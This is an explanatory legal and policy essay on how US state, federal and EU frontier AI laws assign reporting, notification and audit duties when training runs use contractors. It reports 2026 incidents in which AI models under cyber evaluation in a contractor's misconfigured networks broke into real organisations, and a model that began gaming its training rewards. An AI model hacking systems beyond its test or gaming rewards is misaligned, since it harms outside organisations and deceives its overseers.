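# Who must report on and be audited for a frontier AI training run carried out by many contractors

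## Who takes part in a frontier training run, and what has to be reported and audited

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A company makes one through a training run, a computation that sets the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers its behaviour depends on. Each run has a start, an end and a measurable size. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require someone to document the safety of such models and report serious accidents. From 2028 Illinois will also require a yearly external audit. These laws mostly name a single responsible party, but a training run usually involves many. A lead company starts and directs the run, and separate companies working as contractors supply data, computing, software or testing. So it is often unclear who has to report what, and whose records an auditor may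 examine.

### A contractor's fault in 2026

Irregular is a Tel Aviv company that AI developers hire to measure how well their unreleased models can break into computer systems. ComplexDiscovery, a trade news site, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its clients and gives its reported value in September 2025 as $450 million. For each test, Irregular builds a practice network containing a fictional target. Some of these networks were mistakenly connected to the internet. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says its prompts stated that there was no internet access. In six test runs, Anthropic's Claude models reached real systems while searching for the target, and they broke into three organisations.

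Neither company had noticed the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an unrelated break-out by its own models, and had identified all three by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, according to its follow-up assessment. This incident had happened in January, in a test that the same contractor had built, and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

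Irregular's other customers had the same problem. OpenAI disclosed a case on 4 August, and Meta followed a day later. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Meta learned of its breach from Irregular, the reverse of what happened at Anthropic. The developers pointed to a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traced all the later disclosures to the issue that its first customer had made public on 30 July. Irregular was best placed to see that one fault had affected several developers, but it explained that it had timed its own account to follow its customers' statements.

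Four companies could have reported this to an authority. California's law was already in force, but it probably did not require any of them to. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The term covers death or bodily injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophe (more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage), and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Break-ins at a few companies do not obviously fit this definition. CalMatters, in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), called this a high bar and noted that advocates of regulation want it lowered to cover incidents like these.

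### The stages of a run

A run begins with data. The lead company collects text, code and images, and pays people to write examples, set problems and grade answers. Contractors do much of this work. Mercor, for instance, recruits specialists in fields from medicine to literature. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers, the same three that use Irregular.

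A data contractor controls who does the work and how carefully anyone checks it. Its customers' instructions also show it what they want their models to learn. In spring 2026 attackers reached Mercor through a tampered version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library. The breach may have exposed training methods as well as personal data, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. This was a serious leak from work on several frontier models, but on the public facts it was not a critical safety incident, because nobody reported stolen weights or physical injury. A firm like Mercor would normally be unable to tell whether its work went into a training run large enough for the frontier laws to apply.

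In the next stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of pieces. This takes tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The compute provider, which owns or operates the data centre, matters most at this stage. Some lead companies own their data centres and others rent them. A provider that rents to a lead company controls the power, the machines and physical access. It knows how many chips the customer has, for how long, and roughly how heavily they are used, but it does not usually inspect what the customer is computing. A partner developer may also join during pretraining, either contributing an earlier model to build on or taking over part of the training.

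Reinforcement learning comes next. Software sets the model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. Each task, together with its setting and scoring rule, is called an "environment". Lead companies write some environments themselves and buy others. Faults are common. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of a reinforcement learning run for its model Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as exploitable scoring and broken tasks. Anthropic did not break down the flagged environments by who had built them. An outside supplier would know an environment's task and scoring rule, but only the company running the training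 sees what the model learns from them, so a defect can start with the supplier and be discovered only by that company.

Testing is nominally the last stage, but in practice it overlaps with the others. The model in Anthropic's January incident, for example, was an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a copy saved before the model was finished. Irregular designs the scenario, picks the fictional names and sets up the network. It typically runs thousands of simulations across several models and has 48 to 72 hours to do it. The lead company keeps the weights and gives the tester remote access to the model. Both can read the transcripts, and Anthropic says both could have read them more thoroughly. That would have been laborious, since Irregular estimates that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in.

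By the end of August, Anthropic had asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to verifying the set-up before each evaluation, stating what is in scope, and monitoring runs continuously. Testers make these commitments to Anthropic as their customer, and no regulator is involved.

One can think of a frontier training run as a temporary project, in which several parties work together on one task for a limited time and then separate. The usual example is a building site, which, like a training run, has a lead party, many trades and an end date.

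One can also think of a frontier training run as a supply chain, in which established companies sell the same service to many buyers across many runs. Irregular and Mercor fit that description better, and it explains how one mistake could affect three competing developers.

### How the laws measure a run

The laws apply to training runs above a certain size, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step by a computer, such as one multiplication. The relevant thresholds are 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in the EU and 10^26 FLOP, ten times as much, in the American states.

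There are two common ways to estimate the figure for a run. One starts from the model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (pieces of text processed)

The 6 arises because each weight takes part in about two operations per piece of text when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. A model with 1 trillion weights, trained on about 17 trillion pieces of text, comes to roughly 10^26. (Some models use only a fraction of their weights at a time, and then only that fraction counts.) The other estimate starts from the hardware:

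FLOP ≈ (chips) × (operations per second per chip) × (share of that speed achieved) × (seconds)

Thirty thousand chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second and achieving 40% of that in practice, would take about 96 days to perform 10^26 operations and less than 10 days to perform 10^25.

The lead company has the inputs to the first formula. The compute provider has most of the inputs to the second, so it could check a lead company's figure at least roughly if it knew which of the customer's jobs belonged to the run. California's legislators seem to have had a similar check in mind. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and look for ones that parties other than the developer can verify.

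The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "systemic risk", which triggers heavier duties. In California and Illinois, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Both states add the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run.

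Few developers publish their totals, so outsiders often have to guess who is covered. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed xAI and OpenAI as the only publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. Anthropic, whose models broke into three organisations in the case above, was on neither list.

### The duties and their start dates

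The duties fall into six kinds. Some apply to a company, some to a model and some to an event. This distinction matters when several companies share the work.

| Duty | California | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to an authority | None | Yearly disclosure statement by large developers, from 1 January 2027 | Notification of each systemic-risk model, from 2 August 2025 |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish one, from 1 January 2026 | Large developers publish one, from 1 January 2028 | Goes to the AI Office under a voluntary code, from 2 August 2025 |
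| Transparency report on a model | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Model report to the AI Office under the same code |
| Incident report | Within 15 days, from 1 January 2026 | Within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | Serious incidents, from 2 August 2025 |
| Periodic risk summary | Every three months for large developers, from 1 January 2026 | Every three months for large developers, from 1 January 2027 | No quarterly summary |
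| Outside audit | None yet | Yearly for large developers, from 1 January 2028 | No yearly audit |

Illinois's disclosure statement and whistleblower rules start in 2027, and its framework and audit requirements start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives no separate start date for transparency reports, incident reports or quarterly summaries, so these presumably begin when the act takes effect. New York's law starts on 1 January 2027. It also has rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, but it does not require an audit. In the EU, the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give companies until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were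 on the market before August 2025. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026.

California and Illinois do not require anyone to give notice when a particular training run begins. The EU comes closest, because its threshold is based on total training compute and a company may know before training ends that it will exceed that threshold. In Illinois, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop a frontier model. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but it need not list training runs or contractors.

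A safety framework is a company's account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Both states require it to cover, among other things, how the company uses third parties to assess that risk and how it protects unreleased weights. The transparency report is shorter and covers one model. The developer must publish it when it deploys the model, but neither state's law counts giving a model to an outside company mainly for development or evaluation as deployment. A lead company can therefore share a partly trained model with any number of contractors before it owes the public a report. A large developer's report must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

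California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, and Illinois gives them 72 hours after they learn enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law starts the deadline when a contractor finds out. The quarterly summaries cover only the catastrophic risk from a developer's use of its own models inside the company.

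The audit is the newest of these duties, and Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires it, as Skadden noted in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer must hire a third party each year to check its compliance with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and risk summaries. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. Each audit covers the developer's compliance over a year rather than a single training run.

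In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits by independent assessors, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, left out the audit requirement, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts. In 2026 Newsom signed one bill on independent verification organisations and another that creates a registry of AI auditors. On 18 November he proposed mandatory independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026). Such testing would have to cover contractors' work directly, since contractors do part of the work at most of those stages.

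### Who could carry the duties

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that under SB 53 the state trusts frontier companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the technical expertise. Public bodies then verify that evidence. This works best when the company that reports also holds the evidence. In the Irregular case, a contractor held part of it, which raises the question of who else might report.

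The American states hold the party that starts the run responsible, defining a frontier developer as a person who trains a model above the threshold or initiates its training. If the break-ins had been reportable and all three developers had been above the threshold, they would have filed three separate reports about one fault. The EU holds the party that puts the model on the market under its own name responsible. That would usually be the same company, but one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was an unreleased internal research model.

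A legislature could also place the duties on the permanent company, which has revenue, staff and a succession of models, and focus less on who did what in any one run. Or it could give each contractor its own duties. Irregular might then have filed one report covering every affected customer, although in Anthropic's case the customer found the fault. Finally, the legislature could place the duties on the compute provider, which can confirm the size of a run better than any other outsider but probably would not have known about an open connection in a tester's network.

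## The view that the company that starts the run answers for all of it

California, New York and Illinois hold the company that starts a training run responsible for it, no matter how much of the work the company contracts out. The main frontier AI bill in Congress would do the same. A firm that only supplies data, rents out chips or runs tests has no reporting duties under the state laws.

### The case for a single answerable company

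The main argument for this view is that the lead company has control, because it picks its contractors and sets the terms they work on. About a month after the break-ins during Irregular's tests became public, Anthropic asked its outside testers for new commitments, and it needed no regulator to do so. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the data breach there. A company that must answer for its contractors' mistakes also has a reason to choose careful contractors and to pay for the extra care.

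The lead company is also best placed to know when a run should stop, and can stop the run itself. Anthropic could discard three days of Mythos Preview's training on its own authority. A data supplier could only have stopped its deliveries, and a compute provider could have switched off the machines but would not have known that anything was wrong.

The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, depends on this kind of control because an order to suspend work is only useful if it goes to a company that can halt the work. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the Secretary of Commerce could order a frontier developer to suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

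If one contractor supplies chemistry problems and another builds coding tasks, each might reasonably judge its own part harmless. But whether the model can give expert help with a chemical weapon depends on what it has learned from all the training together, and normally only the lead company has the combined model and the records of its development.

Finally, a regulator has much less work when a single company answers for the run. Illinois will receive reports through its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and New York through a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Both states will divide the running costs among the large frontier developers. Neither body looks able to supervise every firm that sells training data. A regulator that took reports from five companies about one run would have to reconcile them, and each company might assume that another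 had already reported. Scott Franklin, a Republican congressman who co-sponsors the federal bill, praised it for focusing on "the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The bill applies the same principle to the organisations that would check the largest developers. These organisations could subcontract specialised parts of an assessment "while remaining fully responsible", according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The state laws contain no such sentence about developers and their contractors, but their definitions have a similar effect.

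### What "initiated" adds to "trained"

The four definitions of a frontier developer are closely related. Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces California's. New York's is in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how closely that version follows California's law. Illinois drew on both laws for its own act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The federal definition comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

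| | Who | What it did | Computing power | Sharing that is not deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A "person", undefined | "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model | The person "has used, or intends to use" enough to pass the threshold | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model |
| New York | A "person", including joint ventures and groups acting in concert | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
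| Illinois | A "person", with nearly the same list as New York | "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model | Enough to pass the threshold, with no mention of intention | Mainly for researching, developing or evaluating the model |
| Federal bill | An "entity", undefined | "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model | Enough to pass the threshold, with no mention of intention | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model |

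The federal bill is not law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent it to committee on 23 July, the day it was introduced. In mid-September it was still with the Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might be eligible for a floor vote in December. The bill would bar states from imposing their own duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, so its definition would largely replace the other three. For now, Davis Wright Tremaine regard the state laws as a de facto national standard, since developers of frontier models will operate in those states anyway.

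The word "initiated" matters when a company contracts out all the work of training. Suppose a company has money and a plan but no chips or engineers. It hires one firm to write and run the training code, rents a data centre from another and buys its data from several more. A court might decide that the company "trained" the model, just as people say they are building a house when somebody else lays every brick. The company could argue that it had never trained anything, but it could not plausibly deny that it had initiated the training.

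The version of New York's RAISE Act that the State Legislature passed in 2025 defined a large developer as a person that "has trained at least one frontier model" and had spent over $100 million on computing for such models. The 2026 amendment added "initiated" along with the rest of California's wording. Summaries sometimes omit that word, as in the law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, which describes a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model. A company that outsources its training could read that and wrongly conclude that the law does not apply to it.

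The word also makes it harder to escape the law by dividing up the work. Suppose a model takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the lead company splits the computation equally among six contractors. Each performs 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. The lead company is still a frontier developer, because it initiated the training and the laws count all the operations that went into the model. If they counted each contractor's operations separately, nobody would be a frontier developer.

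In California and New York, the developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power. A lead company that outsourced everything might argue that only its contractors used the computing power. This argument seems weak, because companies that rent chips use them in any ordinary sense, and because accepting it would leave the word "initiated" with almost no effect.

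All four texts define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which is not yet true of a model in its first week of training. California and New York still cover the company if it intends to pass the threshold. Illinois and the federal bill do not mention intent, so a company on its first large run could claim that it has no frontier model yet and therefore no duties. The words "initiates the training of" weaken that claim, and a court would probably prefer the reading that gives them some effect. An established developer gains nothing from the argument, because its earlier models already bring it under the law.

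None of the four texts defines "initiate". Initiating a run presumably requires more than funding it, since an investor who funds a lab does not usually decide when a run begins. A customer who orders a custom model, sets its size and pays for the computing is harder to classify.

The word "trained" in the definitions also matters, because a contractor that carries out the whole computation on someone else's orders has literally trained the model, and no text exempts it. The definitions reliably cover the lead company, but they do not guarantee that it is the only developer. On 21 May, Illinois senators used the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) to delete wording about companies that modify another company's model, and the enrolled act has nothing in its place.

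### Who can be a developer

More than one company may be behind a run. The Illinois and New York laws both define a person to include partnerships, joint ventures, syndicates and any "group of persons acting in concert". Under either law, an attorney general could treat two companies that plan and start a run together as one developer, even if they never set up a joint company. Neither law specifies which member of the group must file the reports.

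"Acting in concert" probably does not extend to the contractors in the usual case. The phrase suggests a shared plan, and a firm like Mercor may not know which run its work goes into. A partner that helps decide how large the model will be and when training starts comes much closer to being covered.

Both lists end with "any other nongovernmental organization", so public bodies seem to fall outside them. If a government agency commissioned a run, the firm that carried out the training would be a developer, but the agency might not be. New York also exempts Empire AI, a public computing consortium, and accredited colleges in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

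California's law uses "person" without defining it. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the law's definitions are in the state's Business and Professions Code, so a definition of "person" might appear in the general provisions at the front of that code, which govern the whole code unless the context requires otherwise. But the opening sections in Justia's *2009 California Business and Professions Code* (2009) don't define it either.

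Other chapters of the code have their own definitions of "person". The definition for pest control firms, in Justia's *2011 California Code* (2011), covers several kinds of organisation "or any combination thereof", which would suit a joint training run. The definition for unfair competition, in Casemine's *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 17201*, includes "other organizations of persons" but applies only "as used in this chapter", and neither definition extends to frontier AI.

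A company must be a "person" under California's law, because the law refers to developers with affiliates and yearly revenue. The code's general provisions also make the singular include the plural, so two companies can both be persons who initiated the training. Each would then be a developer with a full set of duties. Illinois could also treat the pair as one developer, but California would have less text to rely on if it wanted a loose consortium to file a single set of reports.

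The federal bill's term "entity" is even vaguer. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the definition as covering "any entity" in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained or initiated the training of a frontier model. The term surely includes companies and formal joint ventures, but it may not include individuals or informal groups. Excluding individuals hardly matters, given how much such a run costs, but excluding informal groups might matter.

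### Giving a contractor the model

Like the state laws, the federal bill ties the transparency report to deployment, which means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. All four texts exempt sharing whose "primary purpose" is development or evaluation. So Anthropic did not deploy Claude Opus 4.6 in California's sense when it let Irregular test an early checkpoint in January 2026, and it owed no transparency report on the model at that point.

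The exception makes sense because a large developer's report has to summarise its risk assessments. If handing the model to an evaluator counted as deployment, the developer would have to publish the findings before the evaluator had started.

"Primary purpose" is open to some interpretation, though. If a partner gets early access to give feedback and meanwhile builds the model into its own product, the developer could describe the access as evaluation for quite a long time.

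If a contractor counts as a frontier developer because it "trained" the model, the definition also seems to treat handing the finished model to the lead company for use as deployment, because this makes the model available to somebody else. The contractor would then have to publish a report on a model that its contract may forbid it to discuss. A court could avoid this result by holding that the lead company is not a third party to its own model, but the text does not settle the question.

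A more practical gap is that routine reports may not cover models still in testing. The periodic risk summaries cover only "internal use" of a model, a term the definitions do not explain. In Irregular's tests, the weights stayed with the developer while the model acted inside the contractor's network. That was not deployment, and it is unclear whether it was internal use. If it was neither, outsiders could test a model for months before the developer had to report on it, unless a critical safety incident occurred.

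### What the disclosure statement leaves out

Large developers must file a disclosure statement in Illinois and New York, which gives the regulator one place to send questions. The lead company names three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving government inquiries about the act. Illinois will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without the contact details, and can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information.

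The rest of the statement mostly covers ownership. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, and many such companies have none. Illinois requires a new statement every year and New York every two years. Both also require one after a material change to the information or a transfer of the frontier model's ownership.

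Neither New York's list of contents nor Illinois's includes contractors. A compute provider would appear only by coincidence, for instance if it owned 6% of a private lead company, and the statement would then describe it as an owner. An official who learned of a fault at a testing firm could not use these filings to find out which other developers employed the same firm, though that was the most useful thing an official could have known in the summer of 2026.

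Fixing this might not take a new law. In both states the statement must contain "all the information required by" the agency or office that receives it, in addition to the items the legislature listed. An agency could therefore add a question about contractors to its form. If the statutory list were complete, as a developer might argue, the quoted phrase would be pointless.

### Whether one company can see enough

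One objection is that a lead company cannot report what it does not know. Anthropic, for example, did not know that Irregular's networks were open. Defenders of the single-party rule reply that the lead company can use its contracts to get the information it needs. It can require a contractor to keep logs, allow inspections, report faults quickly and impose the same requirements on its own suppliers. Lawyers call a contract term that passes a legal duty down to a contractor a flow-down clause.

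The Irregular case gives this reply a good deal of support. A duty to confirm before each test that the network was closed would probably have exposed the fault, and Anthropic now asks its testers to commit to this. Anthropic also had access to the evidence, since it found the first three incidents within a day of starting to look. A second reporting party might have helped, but an earlier search by Anthropic would have helped too.

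Contracts work less well for more distant suppliers. Anthropic cannot easily oblige Irregular to reveal what happened in OpenAI's tests, because OpenAI will want its own contract with Irregular to forbid that. A large cloud company may refuse inspections by a smaller customer. Some parts of the supply chain are not covered by any contract, such as LiteLLM, the free library through which attackers reached Mercor.

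The bigger weakness is that the state laws do little to make the lead company write such contracts. The deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer itself learns of it, so arranging to hear sooner only brings the deadline forward. Illinois and New York forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but they excuse statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A lead company that honestly repeats a contractor's mistake may therefore be excused, and the contractor had no duty to report. The outcome depends largely on whether a court thinks it reasonable to rely on a contractor without checking. The Illinois audit may add some pressure, since the auditor must assess internal controls that extend to the developer's contractors.

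The rule can also be weaker for companies with little revenue. The main penalties in Illinois and New York, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large frontier developers. A new company that raises money from investors and outsources its whole run could have too little revenue to count as one. It would still have to publish a transparency report and report critical incidents, but it would not face these penalties if it didn't.

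The rule is less unfair than it sounds to a lead company whose contractor was at fault. These laws mostly require the company to file documents, follow its own safety framework and pay penalties if it fails to, and they don't make it pay for all the damage. New York's act expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. Both New York and Illinois also preserve everyone's duties under other laws, so a careless contractor can still be sued for negligence or breach of contract.

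The single-party rule seems right about who should sign the reports, but it seems to require the signatory to find out too little. The federal bill is stricter with the organisations that would verify developers' work. To get a licence, they would have to name the subcontractors they plan to use and describe those subcontractors' technical qualifications. The sponsors could ask the same of developers, at least for the contractors that handle an unreleased model, which would add perhaps a page to each filing.

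## The European rule that the company bringing the model to market answers for it

The EU's AI Act treats a model as a product and holds responsible the company that brings it to market, which it calls the "provider". Article 3(3), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a provider as a person, public authority, agency or other body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark", whether or not it charges for the model. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity.

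A company that has a model developed and releases it under its own name is the provider, even if it buys the data, rents the chips and pays another firm to run the training. The firm that ran the training has no duties as a provider, because it did not bring the model to market.

The Commission's own examples suggest that a company that develops a model is a provider only if it also places the model on the market, but the grammar of the definition allows another reading. The phrase "and places it on the market" could apply only to a company that has a model developed by somebody else. Anyone who develops a model themselves would then be a provider, whether or not they ever released it. That reading would cover laboratories that keep their models to themselves, but also every contractor that trains a model to order.

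### Commissioned models, repositories and consortia

The European Commission published those examples in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

In the EU, if company A has a model "developed on its behalf by actor B" and places it on the market, A is the provider. B does not become a provider by carrying out the whole computation, although it presumably would if it kept a copy and released it under its own name. The American laws leave open whether such a contractor becomes a developer alongside its customer.

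If B instead trains a model on its own behalf and supplies it to A in the EU, and A builds a chatbot on it, B is the provider of the model because supplying it to A placed it on the market. A may be the provider of the chatbot. The model's provider therefore depends on whether B was acting for itself or for A, but a contract could describe much the same work either way, especially if B starts from a model it already has. For disputes about who modified a model, the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights, which would be a sensible test here too.

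A contract can also move the duties to another company. If B supplies its model to A outside the EU, and A's product later reaches the EU, B is normally the provider. But if B has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", A becomes the provider instead. A would then need B's cooperation to document a model that A did not train. An American laboratory that wanted to avoid the Act could shift the duties to its customers in this way.

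If A develops a model and uploads it to a repository that C runs, A is the provider. C distributes the file, but it did not develop the model or put its own name on it. By the same reasoning, a company that only rents out computing hardware should not count as the provider either.

When a consortium has a model built by several organisations and places it on the market, the Commission says that "usually the coordinator of the collaborative or the consortium is the provider". The consortium itself might be the provider instead. The Commission will decide case by case, but it does not explain what the decision would depend on. The phrase "other body" in the definition of provider looks wide enough to cover a group with no legal form of its own. The definition also expressly includes public authorities, which the New York and Illinois lists seem to leave out.

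One practical reason to prefer the coordinator as provider is that a provider must keep the model's documentation up to date for as long as the model is in use, and a consortium may dissolve once the training is finished. But a coordinator that mainly organised meetings and handled money may not hold the training records. The members would do well to agree before the run who will be the provider and what the others must hand over, though the Commission need not accept their choice of provider.

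An outside company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change is large. The rough threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original model. A contractor that fine-tunes a model on the provider's behalf does not become a provider, because the Commission counts that work as part of the original model's development.

This rule makes the responsible company easy for the regulator to find, because its name is on the product and a company based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before the model goes on the market. The rule has no revenue threshold, unlike the main penalties in New York and Illinois. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a company with no sales could face a large fine. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, which may worry a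 large company more than the fine.

### Notice before there is a product

The Act has one duty that can fall due long before release. Article 52, as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires "the relevant provider" to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". For most purposes, that condition is the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

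Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pretraining starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period begins then. The cluster of 30,000 chips described earlier would pass 10^25 on the tenth day of its 96-day run. Even a company that had not foreseen this would have to notify by about day 24, about ten weeks before its training ended.

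At that point nobody has placed anything on the market, so on a literal reading there is no provider yet. There may not be a general-purpose AI model either, since Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company could argue that it owes no notice until release, and that the reference to a threshold that "will be met" covers only models it keeps training after release.

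The argument is probably wrong. The Act's preamble says providers can know before they finish training a model whether it will pass the threshold, which makes little sense if nobody can be a provider until training is over. The Commission applies the duty to companies that are training, or planning to train, a model "with a view to placing the model on the market". Its help page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, says the duty arises when providers know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

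The company that plans to release the model in the EU must notify the Commission, even if a contractor does all the training. In a consortium, that company will usually be the coordinator. The contractor has no duty to notify, although it may be the first to know that a run will be larger than planned. Article 52 does not specify whose knowledge starts the two-week notification period. A lead company would be unwise to rely on not having known, because the Commission can designate an undeclared model itself and fine the provider for failing to notify.

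The computing figure in the notice can also depend on contractors' work. The provider should count all the computing that contributes to the model's abilities, including what is used to generate non-public synthetic training data. If a supplier generates 100 examples and the lead company keeps the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts. If a partner contributes an earlier model's weights as a starting point, the computing used to train that earlier model counts too. The provider can leave out computing used for testing and for training separate models that only score the main model's answers.

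Suppose a lead company plans to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP itself, and a data supplier uses another 2 × 10^24 to write practice problems for the model. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, but the lead company would not know this unless it asked the supplier. The Commission allows estimates a 30% error margin, which is larger than the supplier's whole contribution. A contribution of this size hardly matters for the very largest runs, which pass the threshold many times over, but it matters more for models just above the threshold. There may be many such models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

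The notice is short. It gives the estimated amount of computing to two significant figures and explains how the estimate was made. The Commission's list of what the notice should cover does not include contractors. Still, the notice gives a regulator information about a particular model, possibly before training starts.

### What the Code of Practice asks

Most developers of the largest models show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted in 2025. The Commission then focuses on whether they follow the Code, and if it fines them, it may reduce the amount because of commitments they have carried out.

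In the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories commit to defining who in the company oversees systemic risk, manages it day to day, monitors it and provides assurance that the arrangements work, and to giving those people adequate resources. This mostly divides responsibility within the signatory and does not transfer any to the firm that supplies the data or builds the test network. The chapter's security measures include background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights. These checks would help against a thief on a contractor's staff, but they would have done nothing about Irregular's open networks.

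OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code and Meta did not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). All three used Irregular. Meta has the same legal duties as the others, but it must show that it meets them by other means, such as comparing its own measures with the Code's, and it can expect more requests for information. These differences do not change the contractor's position. In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledged that outside evaluation was still developing and that early methods might be inconsistent.

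### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office could not use its powers over model providers until 2 August 2026. It began with formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other went to unnamed developers and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release.

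In October the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the break-ins, with questions on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before they told the public, as The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported. The requests are an early step and do not mean that the Commission has found a breach of the rules.

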